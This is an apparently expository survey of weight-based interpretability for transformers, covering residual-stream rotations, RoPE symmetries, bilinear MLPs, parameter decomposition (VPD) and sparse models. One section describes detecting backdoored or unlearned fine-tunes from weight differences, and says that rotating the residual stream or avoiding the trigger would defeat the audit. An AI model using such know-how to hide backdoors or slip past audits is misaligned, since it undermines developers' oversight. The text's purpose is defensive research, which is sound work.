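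Normalisation limits which coordinate changes the residual stream allows. Before each attention or MLP part, most recent models apply RMSNorm, which divides the stream vector by the root mean square of its entries. Stretching an axis would change that divisor, but a rotation Q keeps the vector's length, so normalising a rotated vector gives the same result as rotating a normalised one. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves that the network's output is therefore unchanged if one rotates the starting vectors by Q, multiplies every matrix that reads the stream by Qᵀ to undo the rotation, and multiplies every matrix that adds to the stream by Q. The nonlinear functions inside the layers still receive the same numbers. Since all layers add to one stream, the rotation has to be the same throughout, as *ARO* (2026) stresses.

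RMSNorm usually has a learned scale for each entry, which would interfere with a rotation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that one can first merge these scales into the next matrix. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the entries, which singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) derives the rotations that leave that direction fixed. Alternatively, one can convert the model to RMSNorm by moving the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices.

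Ashkboos and colleagues used this freedom to make language models smaller. They rotated the stream so that the directions in which its activations varied most came first, then deleted the last rows and columns of the matrices. They could remove up to 25% of the parameters of Llama-2 70B and OPT 66B while keeping 99% of their accuracy on tasks given without examples. Phi-2, a smaller model, kept 90%. The theorem allows every rotation equally, so they needed activations from real text to choose one.

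Inside a head, one can multiply W_K by any invertible matrix M and undo it in W_Q, because only their product affects the head's output. The same goes for W_V and W_O. For example, *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that doubling the query matrix and halving the key matrix leaves every score unchanged but halves the gradient (the derivatives of the model's error) for the queries and doubles it for the keys. A ranking of heads by the size of their gradients can therefore change even though the model computes the same function.

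Most current models limit this freedom by using rotary position encoding, or RoPE. It groups the entries of each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score becomes

xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ R(i − j) W_K xⱼ

where R(i − j) is a rotation that depends on the distance between the tokens. Any change to the keys now has to pass through R before the queries can undo it. The seven-day model shows why most changes fail. Stretching one axis changed the entries of its rotation matrix, and we had to edit that matrix to match. RoPE's rotations are part of the program, so there are no weights to edit. Only changes that leave these rotations as they are will work, which means rotating or uniformly scaling each plane. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, prove that these changes,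 together with free changes to the values and a reordering of the heads, are the only ones that preserve the function of such an attention layer, apart from exceptional settings of the weights.

Grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, further reduces the freedom to change coordinates. *GaugeQuant* (2026), a method that uses these symmetries to find coordinates in which rounding causes little error, must apply the same rotation of the values to every head in a group. It does not rotate the queries and keys, because RoPE permits too few rotations to reduce outliers much.

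Reordering the neurons between an MLP's two matrices leaves its output unchanged if the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second are reordered in the same way. A rotation would generally change the output, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. Reordering alone can make the weights of two copies of one network look unrelated. Averaging a network's weights with those of a reordered copy will usually damage it, since each average mixes two neurons that compute different things. Tran and colleagues therefore align two attention layers before testing whether error stays low along a straight line between the weights of two models.

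### Why some coordinates are privileged

A basis, or set of axes, is privileged if something in the design or training makes the model more likely to use those axes than random ones. MLP neurons are one example, because of the nonlinear function, and the planes of RoPE are another. The residual stream of an RMSNorm model should have no privileged basis once the learned scales are merged.

In practice, the axes of the residual stream do matter. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) tentatively attribute this to Adam, the procedure most developers use to adjust the weights during training. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient. If the first gradient is (1, 10), Adam's first step moves both weights by the same amount. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient lies along one of them, Adam moves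 straight along the gradient. Its path therefore depends on the axes, even though the function does not. They also rule out two other possible causes, layer normalisation and rounding.

A follow-up post, *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, contrasts Adam with plain gradient descent. If one rotates the weights, trains with gradient descent and then reverses the rotation, the result is the same model that training without the rotation would have produced. With Adam, it is a different model. The effect is likely to remain relevant for some time, because most open models still come from training with Adam, as Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) note in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*

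Coordinates also matter for the super weight in Llama-7B. A random rotation of the residual stream would spread the enormous activation it causes over 4,096 entries, each roughly a sixty-fourth of the original size, and zeroing any single weight would presumably do little harm. The column of weights that contains the super weight would still be essential. Zeroing one weight out of seven billion can therefore ruin the model partly because training favoured particular axes.

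### Measurements that ignore the coordinates

One way around the problem is to measure only quantities that stay the same under every permitted change of coordinates. The token-to-token tables of Elhage and colleagues meet this condition, because their inputs and outputs are both tokens and any change of coordinates in between cancels out.

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, constructs such a quantity for models with RoPE. It measures how much the query–key product changes with the distance Δ between two tokens:

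ρ = average over Δ of ‖W_Qᵀ (R(Δ) − I) W_K‖² / ‖W_Qᵀ W_K‖²

Here, I is the identity matrix, ‖…‖² is the sum of the squared entries, and Δ takes the values 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the maximum text length the model accepts. If ρ is zero, the head's scores don't depend on position at any of these distances, whatever the input. If ρ is high, the head can use position but might not.

Bento compared ρ with the behaviour of induction heads, which continue repeated patterns by raising the score of "B" when "A" reappears after an earlier "A B". Such heads match content, so they should have a low ρ. In four models with 135 million to seven billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and the strength of induction was between −0.55 and −0.74. The ten strongest induction heads were in the lowest 7% of heads by ρ in the best case and the lowest 30% in the worst, Mistral-7B. That model has 1,024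 heads, so ρ leaves about 300 candidates for the top ten. This is a useful shortlist from weights alone, but identifying the strongest induction heads on it still requires running the model.

### Inspecting a model without guessing the right inputs

The practical argument for studying weights is strongest when nobody knows which inputs to try, as with a backdoor. This is a behaviour that someone trains into a model to appear only after a secret trigger, such as a phrase that switches off the model's refusals. Methods that study activations need examples that contain the trigger, which the defender doesn't have, but the model's weights must differ from those of a model without the backdoor.

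Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract a base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version (one trained further on new data). In each layer, they apply the singular value decomposition separately to the differences in the attention output matrix and the second MLP matrix. They take the 20 strongest output directions from each, which gives 40 directions per layer.

While the model runs, their program computes the cosine of the angle between each token's activations and each of these directions, and records the highest and lowest values so far. It flags any input that produces a value outside this range, then widens the range to include it. The nth ordinary input has about a 1 in n chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With t directions, the chance that the nth input causes a false alarm is therefore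 at most about 2t/n.

The table gives results for models with backdoors, after calibration on ordinary chatbot conversations. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses little compute and adds a low-rank matrix to each weight matrix.

| Fine-tuning method | Backdoored responses flagged | False alarms on ordinary conversations |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, four of five triggers | 100% | 0.20–0.42% |
| LoRA, remaining trigger | 66.7% | 0.24% |
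| All weights, three triggers | 93.3–100% | 0.56–0.60% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | 99.8% | 0.70% |

Zhong and Raghunathan summarise the detection rate as 93% to 100%, which leaves out the 66.7% result. They attribute it to the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", which also occur in ordinary conversations. With different words, they report a much better result. The LoRA results are also the least surprising, because a low-rank change is bound to show up in a few singular directions. Models in which training changed all the weights are a better test, and the method did well on them too.

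In one of the models with poisoned feedback, principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which activations vary most, separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it when it had 313 triggered examples, but failed when it had ten. A single direction from the weight difference separated them cleanly without any triggered examples. In all five such models, the weight method flagged at least 98.7% of triggered inputs. A simpler method, which measures how much the activations of the fine-tuned and base models differ, flagged between 11.5% and 97.4%.

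Results for "unlearning", training meant to remove knowledge, were more mixed. The method flagged 95.4% of responses to questions on removed topics in one model, 91.0% in another and 36.2% in a third. Removing the flagged directions from the activations restored 76.9% of the third model's original performance on a test of hazardous biology, so the training had suppressed much of the knowledge without erasing it.

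The same directions can also show what a developer emphasised in fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million conversations through three popular models and had another model describe the conversations that scored highest and lowest on each direction. The descriptions mentioned emoji for 26 directions in Qwen 2.5, one in OLMo and two in Llama 3.1. On 50 new prompts where emoji would be suitable, Qwen used them in 50% of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The match was weaker for other topics. Political content made up 1.7% to 3.7% of OLMo's fine-tuning data, but no description of its directions mentioned politics.

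This method finds directions from the weights alone, but finding out what a direction does requires inputs, so an audit cannot reveal a backdoor if none of its conversations contain the trigger. The base model is also important. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the raw weights instead of their difference from the base model's, detection was perfect for some models and close to chance for others.

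The subtraction makes sense because fine-tuning starts from the base model and so keeps its coordinates. If someone rotated the residual stream of a backdoored model before releasing it, the model would behave identically, but the difference between its weights and the base model's would mostly reflect the rotation. A defender would have to undo the rotation first, for instance by comparing the two models' starting vectors for the same tokens.

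### MLPs without a nonlinear function

Zhong and Raghunathan find directions in single matrices and leave open how the layers compute with them. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, try to read that computation from the weights by changing the design of the MLP. Many current models multiply the input by two matrices, put one of the results through a nonlinear function, and multiply the two results entry by entry. A bilinear MLP omits the nonlinear function:

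output = P((Wx) ⊙ (Vx))

where ⊙ is multiplication entry by entry and P is the matrix that returns the result to the stream. The amount of output along any chosen direction is then a sum of products of two input entries, which one can write as xᵀQx with a symmetric matrix Q. Splitting Q into its eigenvectors v₁, v₂ and so on gives

xᵀQx = λ₁(v₁ · x)² + λ₂(v₂ · x)² + …

This is an exact account of the layer for every input, and finding it requires only the weights and the chosen output direction.

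In a small model that recognises handwritten digits, only a few eigenvalues for each digit were large. The two strongest positive eigenvectors for "5" respond to its horizontal top stroke in different positions. When Pearce and colleagues kept only a few eigenvectors per digit, accuracy fell by about 0.01%. Without running the model, they also used the eigenvectors to build patterns that, when added to an image of another digit, made the model misclassify it as a "3".

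Their main example in language is a small model trained on children's stories. They chose an output direction that is active on words such as "not" and "never" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good". Its matrix Q had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. An input associated with "bad" affects both eigenvectors equally, and the two effects cancel. If "not" is present as well, the positive one wins. The arithmetic behind this is a familiar identity:

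ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)²

The difference of two squares is a product, which is large only if both factors are large. The two eigenvectors predicted the activity along this direction with a correlation of 0.66, or 0.76 when counting only inputs where the direction was active. Pearce and colleagues say they picked this example by hand, but two eigenvectors gave correlations above 0.75 for most of the output directions they tested in three models.

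The change of design makes prediction only slightly worse. After training on the same amount of data, a bilinear model had a loss (prediction error) of 1.337, against 1.321 for the usual design. After the same training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model with 1.1 billion parameters by gradually removing its nonlinear function, which raised its loss by about 0.05.

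A larger concern is that the output directions in the language models come from sparse autoencoders and so depend on a set of texts, whereas in the digit model they are the ten digits. When Pearce and colleagues trained an autoencoder 16 times as long, the average correlation for two eigenvectors rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the autoencoder's error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. How simple the weights look can therefore depend heavily on a dictionary learned from data.

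Most models in use have nonlinear functions between their matrices, so an analyst cannot simply multiply the matrices together. For example, consider a tiny MLP whose first matrix turns a number x into the pair (x, −x). The nonlinear function replaces negative numbers with zero, and the second matrix adds the two results. This MLP computes the absolute value of x, but the product of its two matrices is zero and would give zero for every x.

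Attention is easier to handle because its nonlinearity affects only the shares. Elhage and colleagues point out that if one runs an attention-only model once, records the shares and holds them fixed, the scores for the next token are a linear function of the input tokens. They had much less success with MLPs and left them out of most of their analysis. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024), an earlier paper on bilinear MLPs, notes that researchers had generally treated ordinary MLPs as components they could not break down, except in special cases such as small networks trained on mathematics. In the tiny MLP, the first neuron is active when x is positive and the second when x is negative, so one can replace the layer with a single matrix only after choosing an input.

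## Splitting the weights into simpler parts

The weights that matter can differ from one input to the next, as in the tiny MLP that computes an absolute value. Parameter decomposition builds on this by splitting a model's weight matrices into many simple pieces that add up to the originals, chosen so that the model needs only a few of them for each input.

### Why start from the weights

Most research on the internals of language models describes their activations. One common tool is the transcoder, a network trained to predict an MLP's output from its input. It does this through a much wider layer of units called latents, only a few of which are active at once. An analyst can replace the MLP with the transcoder and describe the model's behaviour in terms of latents, which are often easier to interpret than neurons.

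*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues for studying the weights rather than the activations, because activations are the results of computation, while the weights and nonlinear functions do the computing. A transcoder has a different form from the MLP it replaces, and often a greater capacity, so it can produce the right outputs by a method the original network could not use. For example, a transcoder for the seven-day model could have seven latents, one for each day, and reproduce every answer without containing a rotation.

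Because of this mismatch, a finding about latents doesn't show which weights to edit, and it may not hold for text unlike the transcoder's training data. Pieces of the original weights avoid the mismatch, because any combination of them is a set of weights that the same architecture can run. Attention matrices, which researchers have struggled to describe with transcoders, can also be split into such pieces.

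The argument about where the computation happens is convincing, but it doesn't show that weights are easier to understand. Bushnaq and colleagues' proposed method also still relies on activations to find out which pieces are needed for a given input.

### From APD to VPD

The approach began with Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which split a model into components that were each as large as the model, so storing 100 components took 100 times the model's memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, call APD impractical because of how much computation it requires and how sensitive it is to hand-chosen settings. Their method, SPD, uses much smaller components and tests which ones the model needs for a given input by removing random amounts of the others. In toy models with known mechanisms, SPD identified those mechanisms better than APD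 and avoided APD's tendency to shrink the learned weights.

Random removals can miss serious faults in a decomposition, however. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model with random removals only, they found combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal made the model's predictions worse than chance. Their 2026 method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), searches for such combinations during training.

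### How VPD works

VPD represents each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one matrices, called subcomponents, plus a remainder:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + … + Δ

As in the singular value decomposition, v is the direction that a piece reads and u is the one that it writes. But that decomposition requires perpendicular directions, so it can't have more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. VPD allows more because a model may use superposition, representing more concepts than it has dimensions with directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Training also selects the subcomponents by their effect on the model's final output, so the nonlinear functions in later layers influence which ones it finds. The remainder Δ contains whatever the subcomponents miss.

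At each token position, every subcomponent has a causal importance g between 0 and 1. If g is 0, removing any fraction of the subcomponent at that position should not change the model's output, and if g is 1, all of it must stay. A separate transformer learns to predict these importances from the activations of the model under study. In the main experiment, this transformer's dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, 19 times as many as the 28 million weights it helped to decompose. The decomposition is therefore a very long description of the model if we count every fitted number.

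To test the predicted importances, the program multiplies each subcomponent by a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a number from 0 to 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, while the mask of one with an importance of 0 can take any value from 0 to 1. The remainder always counts as unneeded. The program runs the model with the masked matrices and compares its next-token probabilities, qᵢ, with the original ones, pᵢ. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same:

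D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Stochastic masks use random values of r. For adversarial masks, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts r in the direction that increases D the most. An adversary with no limits would be too strict a test. In a model with superposition, the inactive parts each add a little noise that mostly cancels out, but an adversary could remove the parts whose noise pushes one way and keep the rest. When Bushnaq and colleagues evaluate a decomposition, they therefore require the same values of r for every text in a batch, so that the adversary can only exploit flaws that affect many texts.

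Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses.

| Loss | Penalty | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | D under random masks | Unneeded subcomponents rarely affect the output |
| Adversarial reconstruction | D under the worst masks found | The same, for badly chosen removals |
| Importance | Sum of gᵃ | Each position needs few subcomponents |
| Frequency | Sum of gᵃ log₂(1 + total of gᵃ over the batch) | Each subcomponent has one job |
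| Remainder | Mean squared entry of Δ | The subcomponents add up to the original weights |

The exponent a falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the importance loss closer to a count of the subcomponents in use.

The frequency loss is lower for two specialised subcomponents than for one that is needed twice as often. A subcomponent needed at eight positions adds 8 × log₂ 9 = 25.4 to the loss, whereas two subcomponents, each needed at four positions, together add 2 × 4 × log₂ 5 = 18.6. In some earlier decompositions, a single subcomponent seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when v · x was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative.

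### Why unneeded parts must be removable in any combination

A simpler test would remove all the unneeded parts at once and check the output, but Bushnaq and colleagues describe a worthless decomposition that would pass it. For each training text, the decomposition has a made-up component that produces the right output for that text, with an importance of 1 there and 0 everywhere else. One more component, with an importance of 0 everywhere, makes the total equal the original weights. Keeping only the needed component reproduces every training output, but the decomposition is a lookup table that one can build without looking inside the model, and it gives no information about new texts.

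A similar table for the seven-day model has one subcomponent per day (with each h_k written as a column):

R = (2/7)(h₂h₀ᵀ + h₃h₁ᵀ + h₄h₂ᵀ + h₅h₃ᵀ + h₆h₄ᵀ + h₀h₅ᵀ + h₁h₆ᵀ)

This sum is exact. If the input is Friday (day 4), Friday's subcomponent alone gives a point in the direction of Sunday, the right answer, and so do all seven together. But if we keep only the subcomponents for Friday, Tuesday, Wednesday and Saturday, the result lies 26.0° past Sunday. That is just over half a step (25.7°), so the model answers Monday. The other subcomponents affect Friday's answer, but we only see this when we remove some of them and keep others.

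The rotation R can't be split into specialised parts. Two subcomponents, one for each column of the matrix, are enough to represent it, but every day except Monday needs both.

The stricter test also lets an analyst combine explanations. Suppose one text needs one set of subcomponents and another needs a different set. If the subcomponents that each text doesn't need can be removed in any combination, a model that keeps both sets will give roughly the right output for each text. An analyst could then build up from single texts to an account of a whole type of behaviour.

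### Decomposing a small language model

Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on the Pile, a large collection of text, and decomposed its 24 attention and MLP matrices. They left out the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, of which 9,972 were still in use after training. An average position in the text needs 205 of these, or about nine per matrix, although each matrix has a rank of up to 768.

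The table shows how well the model predicts new text under different masks, with the remainder left out. The last column shows what share of its original training the model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Stochastic masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
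| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Masking raises the loss from 2.71 to 2.94. The original model reached 2.94 after 11.8% of its training, so masking cancels the improvement from the remaining 88%. Few other studies report this measure. Bushnaq and colleagues cite one in which replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million latents gave a figure of 10%. VPD's 11.8% is for all the layers at once, but in a far smaller model, and comparing the two figures assumes that both models used their training equally efficiently.

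Many of the subcomponents are active on recognisable kinds of text, such as opening brackets, conjunctions or words about time. To measure this, the researchers gave a language model several examples on which a subcomponent was active and one on which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. The model did about as well with subcomponents as with ordinary transcoder latents, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

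### Feature splitting and repeat runs

A transcoder with more latents often has several narrow ones in place of a single broad one. This is called feature splitting, and it means the number of concepts an analyst finds depends on the size of the transcoder. In the extreme, there could be one latent for every training example, as in the lookup table.

VPD seems to avoid this. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many subcomponents available. The number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 across this eightfold range, while the number of transcoder latents in use grew roughly in proportion to the number available. (The subcomponent count includes only those active at least once per million tokens, so it is lower than the 9,972 above.) Accuracy and the number of subcomponents needed per position stayed about the same.

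They also looked for splitting directly by counting the pieces in a small decomposition that had more than one close match in a large one. The share was 57.0% for transcoders and 2.7% for VPD. This check is less convincing because a match required a cosine similarity above 0.5 between output directions. When they ran VPD several times at the same size with different random seeds, the best match for each output direction had an average similarity of only 0.48. Many subcomponents would therefore have no match, let alone two.

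The low similarity between runs is also a problem in itself. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to reproduce the activations at each layer, had a similarity of 0.81 when each latent wrote to one layer and 0.61 when latents wrote to several. Transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, scored only 0.44 and 0.35. Comparing both directions of each subcomponent together lowers VPD's similarity to 0.28, though untrained subcomponents score 0.01. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that many different decompositions may be equally faithful to the model. If they are right, VPD's subcomponents are one useful way to divide up the weights, and we shouldn't assume that the model has these parts independently of the method.

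### Attention shared between heads

VPD also decomposes the query–key product of each attention head. If c runs over the query subcomponents and d over the key subcomponents, the score that position i gives to position j is

Σ (v_c · xᵢ) (u_c · R(i − j)u_d) (v_d · xⱼ)

where R(i − j) is the rotation from the model's rotary position encoding. Each term belongs to one pair of subcomponents. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance between the tokens, so an analyst can calculate it for every pair before choosing a text.

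In the model's second layer, one query subcomponent is needed at 96.7% of positions and one key subcomponent at 99.8%. Their middle factor is largest at short distances in several of the layer's six heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. The same pair of subcomponents produces this behaviour across several heads, although researchers usually attribute it to a single "previous-token head".

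Another query subcomponent in this layer responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs. It interacts with one key subcomponent that responds to "it" and another that responds mainly to "there". Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there seems", which can help predict what comes next. The detector is crude, because a verb late in a text can attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

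### Tracing a prediction

Subcomponents can also be the nodes of an attribution graph, which uses derivatives to estimate how strongly each active subcomponent influences the others. The plain-language *Paper Summary* from Goodfire, the company behind VPD, describes a graph of how a model predicts "her" in "the princess lost her crown". One path carries information that the princess is female through attention, and another detects "lost" and raises the scores of pronouns such as "her".

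A second example shows how much such a graph depends on the masks. After "< u , v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of subcomponents that still made this prediction. When they removed all the others, 14 were enough. When they used adversarial masks, they needed 158, and the set of 14 failed completely.

They then removed the second layer's attention output at the last position. In the full model, the probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. In the graph of 158 subcomponents, it fell to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but stayed at about 1 when all subcomponents outside the graph were off. The usual test, keeping a few parts and removing the rest, would therefore have made this attention layer look irrelevant, although the model depends on it.

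Even the larger graph is an incomplete explanation, because it shows which subcomponents influence which others, but one can't calculate the model's output from it alone. Bushnaq and colleagues have only preliminary results on how subcomponents combine in the nonlinear functions, the problem that made ordinary MLPs hard to interpret from their weights.

### Stronger adversaries

The decomposition's main weakness appears when the adversary has more optimisation steps. The KL divergence from the original model is 0.83 after 20 steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents can therefore ruin the model's predictions.

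Bushnaq and colleagues don't think full robustness is desirable, because a strong enough adversary can always exploit the noise from superposition. They propose that a decomposition should withstand the removals people would actually want to make. For example, if someone removes the subcomponents used for biology, the model should still work normally on other topics. This is a sensible standard, but they haven't shown that their decomposition meets it. They also say it is unclear how much robustness analysts need before they can combine explanations.

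### Transcoders under equal conditions

When each method is trained in its usual way, VPD increases the model's loss less than transcoders do for the same number of active parts. This holds whether one counts active parts per matrix, active parts per MLP or total active weights. But VPD trains on the model's final output, whereas transcoders usually train on the activations at each layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer had a general advantage.

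When transcoders replace all four MLPs, the result depends on whether they receive the original model's activations or activations that already contain errors from earlier transcoders. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders.

| Method | Tested as trained | Tested differently |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | 0.18 at best | 2.9–3.5 |
| Transcoders trained with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6–2.2 |
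| Transcoders trained one layer at a time | 0.13–0.19 | 0.56–0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

The best transcoders are more accurate than VPD under the conditions they were trained for, but much less accurate under others. A transcoder trained with errors from earlier layers learns to correct them as well as to imitate its own MLP, so it fails when those errors are absent. Transcoders can be the better choice for reproducing outputs in a known setting while using few active parts. VPD's accuracy is more stable across conditions, which is evidence that its parts are closer to what the MLPs compute.

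### Editing emoticons by hand

A practical advantage of working with weights is that one can edit them. In the third layer's MLP, Bushnaq and colleagues found a subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", but not on ordinary colons. They replaced its output direction with one that raises the score of the letter "o". This edit needed no training, and the edited model completed emoticons as surprised faces, ":o".

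They compared the hand edit with two LoRA adapters trained to make the same change while leaving other predictions alone. The adapter trained on 10 examples caused less unwanted change than the hand edit in the text around emoticons, but more elsewhere. The adapter trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit in both places.

On these results, VPD is not yet a better way to edit a model when training examples are available. Most edits would probably be harder than this one, because the researchers chose emoticons knowing that the model had a few subcomponents devoted to them. However, this was the first editing method they tried. They also used the subcomponent to find the examples for the LoRA adapters, and finding the right places in the text may be as useful as the edit.

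### Models trained to have few weights

Another approach is to train a model whose weights are simple from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe work at OpenAI that forced most weights to be zero during training. For several simple tasks, they looked for the smallest circuit, meaning a set of parts that can do the task with the rest of the model disabled. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary "dense" models with a similar loss. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

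Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, ask whether one can describe the remaining weights one at a time. They set a weight to zero, find the positions where the model's predictions change most, and have a language model write a short program that identifies such positions. They then test the program by restoring the weight only at the positions it identifies. The program passes only if this undoes at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight only at the other positions undoes no more than 25%. It must also identify no more than half of all positions, which rules out descriptions such as "always".

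The table gives the percentage of nonzero MLP weights that passed. The last column includes only weights that passed reliably across ten more text samples.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, children's stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, children's stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
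| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract's range of 12% to 31% for the sparse models matches none of these columns. The figures in the last column are the safest to use. By that measure, weights in the sparse story model pass about six times as often as those in the dense one, compared with about twice as often on a single new text. The percentages differ by up to about 30 points depending on which of four language models writes the descriptions, but the order of the four transformers stays the same.

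Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but that majority includes the zeros, which make up about 98% or 99% of the weights and need no explanation. Most of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable description.

Some of the successful descriptions are more detailed than a description of activations would be. In the story model, one neuron is active on verbs of speech, such as "said" and "whispered". Some of its input weights increase its activity on these verbs, while others reduce it on verbs of thought, such as "believed". The neuron's activation combines these effects in one number, so an analyst couldn't separate them from the activation alone.

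A weight can also appear to have no description because the programs used to describe it are too limited. One weight in the code model affects predictions of closing quotation marks. Programs that could look only at the current token scored −0.98 at best, because a quotation mark alone doesn't show whether it opens or closes a string. When they could also look at the previous eight tokens, the score rose to 0.83, above the threshold of 0.75. The programs still can't express features of meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person. Even a successful description shows only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what it computes.

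Sparse training also requires much more computation. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100 to 1,000 times more than for a dense model of similar ability. Sparse training also produces a new model, whereas people usually want to understand an existing one. Gao and colleagues have begun to address this with "bridges", linear maps that convert between the activations of a dense model and those of a sparse model trained alongside it.

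### Larger models

Yan and colleagues try to get the benefit of sparse weights without training a new model. Their method, Sparse Weight Decomposition, approximates an existing matrix as a product of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros:

W ≈ AB

Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one piece, as in VPD, but the piece takes input from only a few entries of the activation vector and sends output to only a few. For a fixed number of nonzero entries, the program looks for the A and B that best reproduce the matrix's outputs on a small sample of text. One version uses no text and compares only the weights.

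Yan and colleagues applied the method to one MLP matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, a model with about 400 times as many parameters as the one decomposed with VPD. They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, but had to train the nonzero entries further to stop errors from accumulating. They report that, at a matched loss, their circuits need fewer connections than circuits made from transcoders or from a variant of VPD, and that their method needs less than 1% as much data. Standard VPD couldn't reproduce the model closely enough to be included in the circuit comparison. This suggests that VPD may be hard to transfer to other models, though Yan and colleagues tested it on single matrices, whereas Bushnaq and colleagues used it on a whole network.

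Sparse Weight Decomposition, unlike VPD, depends on the axes of the residual stream. The stream can be rotated without changing the model's behaviour, but a piece that took input from three entries would then generally take input from all of them, so the same computation would no longer look sparse. This is a weakness because training isn't guaranteed to produce useful axes, though it seems to in practice. VPD's subcomponents rotate with the stream, so the model still needs the same number of them for each input.

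## Gradients and linear regions

Weight matrices and their pieces describe a model one step at a time. To describe all the steps together, one can treat the model as a single function and measure how its output changes when its input changes slightly. One can also hold the input fixed and measure how the output changes when the weights change slightly.

### Jacobians and attribution

If a function turns n numbers into m numbers, its Jacobian J is an m × n matrix of derivatives. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes as input j changes. For a small change δ,

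f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ

The seven-day model's scores, h_j · Rx, are linear in x, so the Jacobian is the same at every point and its linear approximation is exact for changes of any size. A language model's Jacobian varies with the text, and the approximation holds only for small changes to that text's vectors.

Researchers use derivatives to estimate which parts of a model affect an output. Suppose M is a score of interest, such as how strongly the model prefers one name to another, and an attention head has activation a on one prompt and a + δ on a slightly different one. The direct test, activation patching, puts a + δ in place of a, runs the rest of the model and records the effect:

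Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching estimates this effect as ∇M · δ, where the gradient ∇M is the list of derivatives of M with respect to the activation. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) points out that the direct test needs a separate run for every component on every prompt. Attribution patching estimates all the effects for a prompt with one backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients in training. Attribution graphs over subcomponents use derivatives in a similar way.

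The product ∇M · δ doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. In the stretched seven-day model, the first entry of every δ doubles and the first entry of the gradient halves, so the product stays the same, although the size of the gradient changes.

### A slope with the wrong sign

A small function shows how a correct derivative can give a wrong explanation:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(x − 1)

ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, replaces negative numbers with zero. A network with one input x and two ReLU neurons can behave differently in three ranges of x.

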